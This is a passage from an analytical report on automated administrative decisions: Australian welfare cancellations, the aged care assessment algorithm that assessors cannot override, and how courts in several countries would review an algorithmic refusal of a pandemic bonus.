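The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Among other changes, it recommended more face-to-face support and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. It also recommended that staff take each person's circumstances into account before starting to recover a debt. This last recommendation comes closest to a check against the facts, but it applies to recovering debts, not calculating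 them.

### A change from "must" to "may"

Unlike Robodebt, a second Australian system had an official who looked for the facts, but that official answered only part of the legal question. Since 2018 the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised unemployed people who repeatedly miss appointments, fail to search for work or neglect other conditions of their benefit. Contracted employment services record most of these failures as demerits. After five demerits and two checks of whether she can meet the conditions, a job seeker enters the "Penalty Zone". For failures there without a reasonable excuse, she loses one week's payment the first time and two weeks' payment the second. The third time, she loses the benefit, receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again.

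Until April 2022, the law required the authority to cancel the benefit at that point. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances, even if the person had no reasonable excuse. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

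The agencies did not change the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), an official at Services Australia, which had taken over the work of the Department of Human Services, still decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official found none and recorded the failure, the system cancelled the payment immediately. The software did not allow for the new decision, and the officials did not consider it themselves.

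The woman with appendicitis would have had some protection here because illness can be a reasonable excuse, but a man who overslept would not. Under the amended law, an official could have spared him if losing four weeks' payment would make him homeless, but nobody asked whether it would. In German general administrative law, the same one-word change would normally have ruled out a fully automated decision. Australian social security law lets the responsible department use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as decisions of the department's head. The Ombudsman's guidance says that the courts have not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and advises agencies to get independent legal advice before they automate one.

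The cancellations affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. Some reports, including IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands*, give the number as 9,642, apparently because the marker for footnote 2 was mistaken for a digit. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) confirms the lower number and counts 985 decisions, since some people lost their payments more than once. Indigenous Australians made up 46 per cent of those affected but 16 per cent of the people using the employment services.

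The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) later reviewed the cancellations and chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had exercised the discretion properly. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended compensation in 651 cases, about two thirds of the total. The reviewers were reconstructing decisions up to three years old and knew that the agencies had been at fault, so they may have been generous. They may also have turned some people down because the records contained too little information. Even so, the department's figures suggest that most of these people should not have lost their payment.

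### Tests against the wrong standard

The mistake began when officials were drafting the amendment. DEWR believed that the new wording would only give existing practice a better legal basis. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers knew how the automation worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the amendment meant. In April 2021 Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and called a discussion "critically important". After a meeting, DEWR wrote that it expected no changes to processes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

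Both agencies had quality assurance, but none of it was likely to find this error. DEWR tested new software against its business rules but could not show that it tested those rules against the Act. If the rules required cancellation whenever there was no excuse, a program that cancelled the payment would pass. DEWR's other reviews mainly covered individual decisions, such as whether an employment service had recorded a demerit properly.

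Services Australia checked whether decisions had a basis in law, but its staff believed the automatic cancellations were lawful, so they saw nothing to report when the system behaved as usual. A special team investigated serious harm to customers, but it looked for signs of poor administration, and these cancellations seemed normal. The agreement between the agencies required Services Australia to provide only case studies of penalties, and only when DEWR needed them.

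Reviewers who started from the amended Act might have found the error in the first file they checked. They would have had to look for who decided that cancellation was appropriate and where that person recorded the reasons, and no file could have contained either. The Ombudsman had made a similar mistake with Robodebt in 2017, when he relied on business rules that did not follow the law.

Discretionary decisions also depend on what officials know. The Commonwealth Ombudsman observed interviews with job seekers and found that the information from employment services was often minimal and generic. The outcome depended most on how well job seekers could argue their case and whether they were willing to discuss private matters with a stranger. Between July and September 2024, 61 per cent of Services Australia's findings that someone could not meet the conditions were based on newly disclosed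 information. An official who had read only the existing file would probably have missed much of it.

### Ten months before the cancellations stopped

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to request formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, and in the meantime job seekers bore the risk that it was acting unlawfully. The Commonwealth Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have acted in September, but found that the draft advice gave the department enough reason to stop well before July.

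The department has since paused several other penalties. A review by the consultancy Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found that the computer system had become increasingly unstable and that nobody could give assurance about its decisions. In DEWR's *Secretary’s statement in response to the Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the head of the department accepted all the recommendations. These included keeping the cancellations paused until the system complied with the law, and training staff in how to exercise discretion. Services Australia accepted the five recommendations addressed to it.

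By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of $872,963.80, or about $1,445 each, roughly what they would have received in the four weeks without payment. Anyone who had also paid for a loan or a late rent payment had to make a separate claim and provide evidence up to three years old. DEWR's first letter did not give the date of the cancellation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach neither fair nor reasonable because the agencies had made the error and were leaving job seekers to document its effects. Robodebt had placed a similar burden on people who no longer had their payslips. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the criticism.

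The total number of unlawful cancellations may be much larger. The same report mentions concerns about a different power, used to end payments to people who do not re-establish contact within four weeks. It cites an analysis reported by the Guardian that put the number of people affected at more than 300,000, but the Ombudsman did not investigate those cases.

### The promised law on automated decisions

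The 2022 amendment had also required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules on fairness, transparency and accessibility in digital employment services. More than three years later, the department had still not issued it. DEWR had prepared a draft but put it aside after the Royal Commission's report so that the rules would match a general law on automated decisions. The Ombudsman pointed out that the department could have issued the rules and revised them later.

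Australia has not yet enacted a general law on automated decisions, although the Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. The Commission said that people affected by an automated decision should have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the business rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems. These measures would make errors easier to discover, but they would not require an official to check the facts before a decision takes effect.

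iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation held from November 2024 to January 2025. Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that the government again announced in July 2026 that it would develop a framework, with the Attorney-General in charge.

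Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, then introduced a bill on 7 September (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The bill would implement both of the Commission's recommendations on automation and require human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The government is unlikely to help pass it. An article on the website of Kate Chaney MP (2026) reports that the government prefers to develop its own safeguards and was still consulting on them.

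Other legislation could extend automation in the meantime. In June 2026 Santow and Sacher (2026) criticised a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, because the bill would permit automated decisions with few safeguards. Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, and Sacher want the bill to specify which decisions are safe to automate and to provide for effective oversight and review.

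## Australian aged care assessors who may not change the result

The Australian job seekers whose payments stopped automatically had a right to an official's judgment, but the software gave officials no chance to exercise it. In the country's home care programme, an assessor talks to an older person, enters the findings and receives a result. Since November 2025, the law has not allowed assessors to replace that result, even when it looks clinically wrong to them.

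### From the interview to the funding level

Support at Home pays for services such as cleaning, gardening and food preparation so that older people can stay in their own homes. More than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The federal Department of Health, Disability and Ageing runs the programme but pays other organisations to assess applicants. Their five-year contracts are worth $1.5 billion, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*.

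An assessment has four steps:

1. The assessor interviews the person and fills in a structured digital questionnaire, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It combines 11 established tests and covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs.
2. An algorithm applies fixed rules to the answers and assigns a funding level.
3. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money.
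4. The assessor prepares a support plan and can approve some services, within the limits of the result.

Aged care funding has eight levels. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* gives the annual amounts as A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. A result one level too low costs the person between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, and the average gap between neighbouring levels is about A$9,600.

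The priority category can matter just as much. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint from a family whose mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. One complaint cannot show how often this happens, but when a disease is progressive, a funding level that was right at the interview may be too low by the time the money arrives.

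Australian assessors have met the person and may know exactly why the result is wrong, but they cannot change it. The temporary staff who suspended Child Benefit in Britain were in the opposite position.

### How the power to override disappeared

HelloCare (2026), an aged care news site, reports that assessors had been told they could apply clinical judgment to the algorithm's results, but that they lost this ability, without public consultation or announcement, when Support at Home began. The Aged Care Guide reports evidence from Senate estimates, the hearings at which senators question officials, that nobody consulted care providers or consumer advocates before the change.

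The legal reason appears in an internal email of 14 October 2025 headed "Dot points on override". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released it under freedom of information law in *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The email cites sections 65 and 78 of the new Aged Care Act and the requirement that a classification follow the rules. An assessment delegate, who holds the formal power to decide, therefore cannot choose another level and, in German terms, has no discretion.

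It is less clear whether anyone deliberately chose this outcome. The email dates from less than three weeks before the new system started. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that other released emails show the department warned the responsible minister, Sam Rae, only three days before the start that assessors would have no power to override the result. The department may have discovered late what its own law required, or it may have settled the policy earlier and been slow to tell people.

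The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, later gave some support to the first reading. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him saying that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework". If he is right, the argument for consistency may better explain why the government kept the restriction than how it came about.

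### The case for a binding result

The government's main argument is that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and equitably. Since one extra level costs almost as much on average as a whole level 1 package, an assessor who raises a client's level may make someone she doesn't see wait longer in the queue. If some assessors were more generous than others, a person's funding would also depend partly on which assessor visited.

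However, the algorithm guarantees only that the same answers lead to the same level. Two assessors can still record different answers about the same person, for example if only one of them asks about bad days. To give people with equal needs equal funding, an authority has to check both how assessors fill in the questionnaire and how the program processes it.

The shortage of money is also open to dispute. Head Topics reports that MP Rebekha Sharkie accused the government of underspending by $1.4 billion in the last financial year. That sum would pay to raise about 145,000 people by one level for a year. Rae attributed the underspending to providers' limited capacity. If he is right, the scarce resource is carers' time, and raising one person's level could still leave less help for another.

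In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), broadcast on 4 June, Rae also defended the reform on grounds of speed. He disputed that the government had simply left human intervention out, called the earlier process unfit for purpose, and said that in the worst cases people had waited ten months just for an assessment. The Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals. Delays are a good reason to have a program calculate the level, but a weak reason to prohibit an override, which takes extra time only when the assessor disagrees.

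The department also argues that wrong results come from what assessors record, as The Medical Republic reported in *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, replied that the department had missed the point.

The department's argument holds for only some errors. In an invented case, a man with Parkinson's disease moves well for a few hours after taking his medicine but often falls in the evening. The assessor visits in the morning and records that he walks safely. This input is wrong, and she can correct it without any power to override the result. But if she asks about the evenings and records the falls accurately, and the rules still give them too little weight, his level will be too low and better recording cannot help him.

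An assessor who wants to help but may not change the result has an incentive to exaggerate another answer until the program produces the level she thinks is right. The file then looks regular, but the exaggeration corrupts the data the department would need to improve the rules. An open override would instead record her disagreement and her reasons for others to check. A ban on overrides may therefore lead assessors to hide their professional judgment rather than stop using it.

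### The case against it

Critics doubt that the rules are accurate enough to be binding. According to Hindustan Times, researchers developing such a tool would ideally assess many older people, establish what care they needed, and then follow them to see whether the services led to good outcomes. No public evidence shows that anyone did this for the IAT. Instead, experts estimated from the answers how much support each person would need, although experts can disagree even when they use good tests.

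The article adds that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that these errors compound. If each test were right 95 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57 per cent of people. This calculation exaggerates the problem, because a small error in one test may not change the funding level and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But it does show that the quality of the individual tests is a poor guide to the quality of the combined result.

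Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, told HelloCare that the group had intended the tool to take account of assessors' notes and adjustments. She regards the final version as a betrayal. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits, co-payments and higher prices among the features of the programme that too often speed up older people's decline. It does not isolate the harm caused by the algorithm.

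The Aged Care Guide reports that Peter Willcocks, who sits on a panel that advises the government on aged care, sees a parallel with Robodebt. The comparison is fair in one respect, because in both cases an official who saw the error could not prevent the result. But Robodebt's averaging was unlawful, whereas the IAT starts with an interview and the law requires the delegate to follow the IAT's rules. A court could find the classification lawful without addressing the clinical objection to it, so critics have mostly asked Parliament to change the law.

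Letting assessors override the algorithm has risks. An assessor can replace a correct result with a wrong one, including by lowering a person's level, and she may respond more to a persuasive family than to a person who lives alone and complains little. Written reasons and regular checks of the overrides would limit these risks, although they would take some of the time the reform was meant to save.

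### The Ombudsman's report

In April 2026, the Ombudsman announced an investigation of the IAT. The Australian Human Rights Commission said in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) that human oversight, transparency and review are essential to protecting older people. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central problem, the algorithm itself.

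The 104-page report appeared on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" and found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Under current law, assessors have no authority to replace the results, and public information did not adequately explain how answers lead to a level.

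The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks earlier. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. Reproducibility is a sensible standard, because an expert who has the rules and a person's answers should be able to calculate the same level. It is also more demanding than his office's approach in 2017, when it accepted Robodebt's business rules as correctly reflecting the law.

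Anderson also concluded that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automated decisions, one on transparency and review and the other on independent audits.

The department defended the tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25, which it had used to change the classification algorithm. But the Aged Care Guide reports evidence at Senate estimates that the algorithm was never trialled before its introduction. Both statements can be true, since a trial of the questions does not test the rules that use the answers to set funding. Anderson pointed out that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

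The ombudsman also found weaknesses in the human part of the procedure. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a Guardian article, reports that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. This finding weakens the arguments on both sides. Opponents of an override can ask why people with unverified qualifications should be able to replace a result. But the algorithm depends on answers from the same people, and if errors come from poor recording, as the department claims, that is a reason to check those answers carefully.

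EconoTimes reports that the investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life paraphrases Anderson as saying that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. Without a clinical test, that can only describe cases and concerns brought to his attention, not a share of all results. His central conclusion was that "a reasonable person would, in my view, lack confidence" that the system was fair and consistent.

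The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations is that Parliament should let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. According to Social Mag, Anderson also wanted an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits and better explanations of how to seek a review.

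The government has announced an independent review of how the algorithms set funding levels and priorities, and it intends to publish the report in the first half of 2027. To measure accuracy, the reviewers would need clinicians to assess a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results. A review that only examined the rules and interviewed officials would not establish how accurate the algorithms are, which the Ombudsman also left unresolved.

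### The decisions that changed on review

An older person who disagrees with a result can ask for a review. The Aged Care Guide reported figures from July 2026 on how such requests had ended:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of all 541 | Share of the 224 decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 17.0% | 41.1% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 39.7% | |
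| No legal standing | 102 | 18.9% | |

Reviewers therefore changed about 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on. This high share can't be assumed to hold for all decisions, because the reviewed cases were not a random sample. People who think their level is too low ask for a review far more often than people who are content with it, and those who persist probably have stronger cases than those who withdraw.

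The review figures alone do not show how often the algorithm is wrong, because 132 changes could occur at very different error rates. If 1,000 of 100,000 results were wrong, 132 successful requests would mean that about 13 per cent of the people affected obtained a correction. If 20,000 were wrong, fewer than 1 per cent would have.

Many people with a wrong result may never ask for a review. Hindustan Times notes that people often do not know the reasoning behind their score and that the procedure can be cumbersome and stressful. Someone who is frail or has dementia may also depend on a relative to make the request. About 800 people had asked for a review, according to the article, while there were more than 200,000 assessments in 2024-25.

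The withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some people may have accepted the explanation they received, while others may have given up, obtained a new assessment or died. If half of the 215 had continued, the share of changed decisions would have been about 40 per cent if they had all lost and about 72 per cent if they had all won, instead of 59 per cent.

Even a decided review may not show whether the algorithm was clinically right. If the reviewer has to follow the same classification rules as the delegate, she can correct a wrong answer and rerun the calculation, but she cannot reject a result because it is inappropriate. Some of the 132 changes may therefore reflect recording errors, as the department would argue, and some of the 92 affirmed decisions may be lawful but still give the person too little care. In the Parkinson's case, a reviewer who found every answer accurate would have to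 affirm a level that the assessor thinks is unsafe.

### Override, referral and exceptional circumstances

The Ombudsman's proposal would let a delegate correct a result before the older person receives it, so the person would not need to understand the algorithm, notice the error or have the strength to complain. It would require a change in the law and would work best for errors that only someone who has met the person can see.

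The government has so far preferred narrower remedies. In July 2026 it announced a procedure for assessors to refer results to the department if they consider them wrong. The department described this to the Ombudsman as an escalation process for complex cases. A central team could treat similar cases alike and would soon learn which kinds of illness the rules handle badly. But its members have not met the applicant, and each referral adds a delay. If only complex cases qualify, the procedure also excludes people with ordinary needs whose level is plainly too low. Anderson doubted that the procedure was sufficient.

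A referral also helps only if the person who receives it has a power the assessor lacks. If the Act binds everyone to the same rules, the department can ask for a correction or a new assessment, but it cannot simply choose a higher level.

The third remedy is a review route for exceptional circumstances, which the government expects to open in January 2027. This is probably the enhanced review that, according to Social Mag, it announced on 16 October, ten days before the Ombudsman's report. Anderson welcomed it but still asked for more far-reaching changes. Access to the review will depend largely on what "exceptional" means. Motor neurone disease is rare and progresses quickly, so it may well qualify. A person with arthritis, poor eyesight and mild memory loss has no exceptional condition, but the combination could still make her assigned level unsafe. If the rules give that combination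 too little weight, thousands of people might have the same problem without counting as exceptional.

The three remedies also differ in how well they would expose faults in the rules. Many overrides for people with the same illness would suggest a fault, provided that assessors gave reasons and someone counted the overrides. Referrals could do the same on a smaller scale. The exceptional-circumstances route is the least useful for this, because it treats each error as specific to one person.

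### The Senate inquiry and the override bill

The Senate committee that examined Support at Home published an interim report in November 2026 with 19 recommendations. Head Topics reports that the committee urged the government to change the law immediately so that clinicians could override the algorithms at the point of assessment. Senators argued from the evidence they heard that the algorithms frequently underestimated people's needs, but their argument, like the Ombudsman's report, includes no measured error rate. Head Topics wrongly calls Rae the health minister, so the finer details of its summary may be unreliable.

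A second article, Head Topics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, adds that the committee was concerned about a new priority mechanism for people with complex needs, which critics consider too inflexible. Officials said they were already reviewing the mechanism. The committee's concern suggests that a special route for difficult cases did not satisfy senators who wanted assessors themselves to be able to change the result.

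Support for an override crosses party lines. Twenty-one federal politicians signed an open letter asking the government to restore human oversight. The committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, belongs to the Greens. The main bill comes from Anne Ruston, the opposition's health and aged care spokeswoman. Her Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill 2026 would give assessors back the power they lost in November 2025.

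According to the Change.org petition, the Senate has passed a bill to restore human control and the government is blocking it. The petition is weak evidence of the bill's exact progress because its organiser wants the change and has a partner whose care is at stake. But the committee was still calling for a change in the law in November, so the bill had probably not taken effect by then. The government has promised only to consider the Ombudsman's report carefully.

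## A bonus blocked by an algorithm, and what appeal bodies and courts re-examine

Australian aged care reviewers may be bound by the same rules as the assessors. Reviewers in other legal systems have different powers, which can be compared using a hypothetical case from the Italian Journal of Public Law. A government offers a 5,000-euro bonus to restaurant owners who suffered significant losses in the Covid pandemic. Mrs Ratatouille believes she qualifies and fills in every field of the online application. The platform blocks it and displays a message that she is not eligible, without giving a reason. She cannot correct the application or submit another. When she asks the responsible office, it tells her the block amounts to a formal denial.

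Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, traces the case to a real one that a Dutch scholar presented at a meeting in Rome in 2024. Zußner and Wang (2026), in *Case 1*, describe what would happen in Austria and China, and other scholars do the same for nine more legal systems. Their answers differ on whether the block is a decision she can challenge, who reconsiders it, whether she may present new facts, and whether the reviewer can replace the decision or only send the case back.

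### From a message on a screen to an appeal

Mrs Ratatouille can appeal only if the message counts as a decision. A man in Amsterdam had this problem in August 2021, when he applied online for temporary help with his housing costs. The form stopped him with a message that his costs were too low. He took a screenshot and objected. The city refused to consider his objection because, in its view, applicants stopped by the form have not received a decision.

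The District Court of Amsterdam disagreed in May 2022. It said that even an email can be a decision, and that this message refused him a payment and gave the reason. Barkhuysen and van Boven (2023), in *Rechtbank Amsterdam 17 mei 2022, AB 2023/12*, know of no earlier judgment that treats a screenshot as a decision.

The man still did not get the money. The city had meanwhile let him apply on paper and had refused him again. He argued that the city should have counted his mortgage repayments, so the judge included them in the sum. Interest of 1,858 euros and ground rent of 1,188 euros a year come to about 254 euros a month. Adding repayments of 47 euros a month brings the total to 301 euros, still below the 330 euros the city required.

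In the Netherlands, Mrs Ratatouille would first object to the authority, which has to reconsider the whole decision, and could then go to court. The court can annul the refusal and, if the right outcome is clear, replace it with its own decision.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find the message's status harder to determine under German law, because it might merely inform her that she is ineligible. They conclude that a court would treat it as an administrative act, since the office's reply shows that no other decision will follow. But her enquiry would not count as an objection, because she asked for an explanation without contesting the refusal. Someone who mistakes such an enquiry for an objection could therefore miss the deadline for objecting. German law extends that deadline from the usual month to a year if the authority failed to tell her how to challenge the decision.

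The lack of reasons would not win her the case in Germany. The authority can still supply reasons during the objection or in court. The court will uphold the refusal despite the defect if she does not qualify for the bonus, and will grant the bonus if she does. It will send the case back only if the authority still has discretion, and an official must then decide without the algorithm.

An Austrian administrative court examines the facts most fully. It must make its own findings rather than simply adopt the algorithm's result, add to the authority's investigation where necessary, and decide whether she should receive the bonus.

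Mrs Ratatouille may face an obstacle before she gets that far. Zußner (2026) explains in *Austria* that an authorised person must normally approve a formal decision, and that without this approval the law treats the decision as never issued. Austrian tax law avoids the problem by treating automated decisions as approved. Zußner accepts the block on the bonus as a formal refusal, but if the bonus law had no similar provision, the authority could argue that it had not yet decided anything. She would then have to complain about its failure to decide, which she could normally do only after six months.

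Anthony expects that she would win a judicial review in Britain. The authority in effect invited her to apply and then rejected her arbitrarily, which he thinks no reasonable authority would do. Fairness would probably also have required it to give reasons, although the common law imposes no general duty to do so. Winning would help her less than in Austria, because the court would normally cancel the refusal and leave the authority to decide again. Parliament has created tribunals for most British social security benefits that can hear new evidence and replace the decision, but a one-off pandemic bonus might well not have one.

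| | Austria | Germany | Netherlands | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can she challenge the block? | Yes, as a formal refusal | Yes, because the office treats the matter as closed | Yes, following the Amsterdam judgment | Yes |
| Who reconsiders it? | An administrative court | In some states the authority first, then an administrative court | The authority, then an administrative court | A court, by judicial review |
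| May she bring new facts? | Yes | Yes | Yes, above all when she objects | Only in limited circumstances |
| Can the reviewer replace the decision? | Yes | Yes, if the authority has no discretion left | Yes, though the court may send it back | Normally not |

### A burst pipe under two kinds of review

The hypothetical does not explain why the algorithm refused her, so an invented reason is needed to compare the outcomes. Suppose a restaurant qualifies if its takings fell by at least 30 per cent between spring 2019 and spring 2020. If it had to close in spring 2019 for reasons beyond the owner's control, the law uses spring 2018 for comparison. A burst pipe closed Mrs Ratatouille's restaurant for two months in spring 2019. The form asks only for the takings in 2019 and 2020:

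| Spring | Takings | Fall to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60,000 euros | 70% |
| 2019, closed for two months | 20,000 euros | 10% |
| 2020 | 18,000 euros | |

A court that can fully review the facts asks whether she is entitled to the bonus. She brings her accounts for 2018 and a letter from her insurer about the pipe. The court finds that her takings fell by 70 per cent and awards her 5,000 euros.

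A court that reviews only legality asks whether the authority reached its decision lawfully. A refusal looks reasonable on the figures in the file, because the applicant entered them herself and they show a fall of 10 per cent. If a court considered only those figures, it might also find no manifest error of assessment, in the sense used by EU and French courts.

She could still win a legality review by challenging how the authority established the facts. She could argue that it should have asked about closures, since the law makes them relevant. In England she could also rely on a 2004 Court of Appeal judgment, E v Secretary of State for the Home Department. It allows a court to set aside a decision for a mistake about an established fact if the mistake mattered and the person was not responsible for it. The insurer's letter could prove the closure, and nobody could blame her for omitting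 the closure from a form with no field for it. If she won, the court would send the case back to the authority, and she would wait for a new decision.

The gap widens if the authority disputes the fact. Suppose an official reconsiders the case and concludes that the repairs took only two weeks, and that Mrs Ratatouille used the other six for a renovation she had already planned. The plumber's invoice supports her account, but an email to a decorator supports the official's. A full-review court, such as one in Vienna, can question the plumber and the decorator, find that the pipe caused the whole closure and award her the 5,000 euro bonus. A court limited to legality, such as one in London, will uphold the refusal if the official considered the evidence fairly and could reasonably reach that conclusion.

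Lanna expects Mrs Ratatouille to have the refusal annulled in France for a formal defect, because the message did not mention that an algorithm had made the decision. Annulment would not establish what she earned in 2018, so she would still need somebody to consider the pipe.

### What the file must contain

Even a court with full powers needs to know how the authority arrived at its result. For a review to work, the authority should keep five things:

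- The inputs, including where each came from. The file should show that Mrs Ratatouille entered 20,000 and 18,000 euros, and which questions the form asked her.
- The version of the rules that the program used that day. If the authority later adds a question about closures, running the new version would not reproduce the old refusal.
- The result, including the requirement that she failed and the exact message on her screen.
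- What an official looked at, when, and whether the official contacted anyone. If no official was involved, the file should say so.
- The reasons that link the facts to the law, with the date on which somebody wrote them.

Parona, who answers for the EU, notes that a deterministic algorithm always gives the same result for the same inputs, so a reviewer can work out afterwards which requirement the applicant failed. The reviewer can do this only if the authority has kept both the inputs and the version of the rules it used. French authorities must already be able to supply some of this information on request, including the data, their source, and the parameters and weights applied to the person.

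A reviewer may not need the source code. According to Conticelli, the Austrian view is that an applicant must understand which factors led to the refusal, and that this may be possible without the code. One sentence stating that the program compared 2020 with 2019 would be more useful to Mrs Ratatouille than the code. The code matters if the program does not follow the stated rule. D'Ancona reports that Italian courts must be able to examine the whole process, from building the algorithm to entering the data.

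The record of what an official did also determines what the court is reviewing. An administrative court in Naples observed in 2022 that a judge may have to make an assessment "for the first time on a 'human' level". If the authority gives reasons only after the claimant sues, as German law allows, its lawyer may be defending a result that no official ever considered. Those reasons may be correct, but they don't show that anyone checked the case at the time. Dates in the record let a court distinguish a check made at the time from reasons added later.

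### Whether a check on appeal is enough

Supporters of automation can argue that an authority needs officials to review only the cases people dispute. If the law leaves no discretion, an official who checks every refusal will mostly repeat a correct calculation. Appeals direct staff time to the doubtful cases, and the person who appeals can supply facts missing from the file. French law is largely based on this reasoning.

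Reviewing refusals only on appeal can take much less staff time than reviewing all of them. Suppose a program refuses 100,000 applications. If an official spends 15 minutes on each before the refusal takes effect, the work takes 25,000 hours. If officials instead review only the refusals that people appeal, and 5,000 people appeal, the work takes 5,000 hours at an hour per appeal.

The objection is that most people who receive a wrong decision may never appeal. Suppose that 10,000 of those refusals are wrong and that one in five of the people affected appeals successfully. The authority would then correct 2,000 errors and leave 8,000. An earlier check would correct more errors only if officials found more than 20 per cent of them. They would find few burst pipes by rereading the forms, so they would have to contact applicants, and 15 minutes might not be enough for that.

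Appeal rates vary too much for any single figure to be conclusive. Few older Australians ask for a review of their aged care assessment, while South Africans lodge about a million grant appeals a month. Barkhuysen and van Boven are certain that the Amsterdam form turned away other people who did not know they could object, or who gave up when the city rejected their objection. They give no figures, but their claim is plausible because the city itself denied that there was anything to object to. They add that people who apply for such payments are often those who most need legal protection.

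Appeals can help people who don't appeal if the authority corrects the underlying rule for everyone. With Robodebt, the Australian department did not correct its rule, even after it lost cases at the tribunal. The whole system can also be challenged in court. In 2020, Daly thought the English exam algorithm might be open to challenge under a test of whether a system created a real risk of more than a minimal number of irrational decisions. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in 2021, which makes such a challenge harder.

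The other part of the objection is delay. The man in Amsterdam waited nine and a half months from his online application to the judgment. A restaurant that needs a pandemic bonus to pay its rent may go out of business in that time.

One reply is to suspend the decision until the review is over. In Germany and Austria, a challenge generally suspends a decision that takes something away. In the Netherlands and Britain, the person normally has to ask a court for a suspension. If an authority has cut a benefit, suspension restores the full payment. German law makes an exception for cuts to basic income support, so the woman with appendicitis might also have to ask a court.

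Suspending the refusal would not give Mrs Ratatouille the bonus. She would need a provisional payment, which she would have to repay if she lost. American law also protects applicants less than people who already receive a benefit. Goldberg v. Kelly requires a hearing before an agency ends welfare payments. For a rejected applicant, Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman say only that she may have other procedural rights. They add that a court might dismiss her case before she could argue about them. In 2021 a federal court dismissed the claim of a man who blamed a computer error for the loss of his pandemic payment, because it did not consider the denial a sufficient injury.

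Zußner considers a court hearing after the decision insufficient under the Austrian constitution. In his view, the person must be able to make a statement before or during the automatic procedure, or the authority must be able to suspend the automated decision and have an official replace it. He accepts that the person can make this statement in the application itself, so a form with a suitable field might be enough, but the platform gave Mrs Ratatouille no such field.

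The Court of Justice was stricter in La Quadrature du Net (2020), which Parona applies to the bonus. It required a person to re-examine an automated result before the authorities take any measure that harms the individual. But that case concerned the automated analysis of communications data to detect terrorists, which interferes much more with privacy and carries a much greater risk of false suspicion. The judgment is therefore weaker support for requiring a human check before every refused bonus, particularly since, under the SCHUFA judgment, a person may in principle intervene after the decision.

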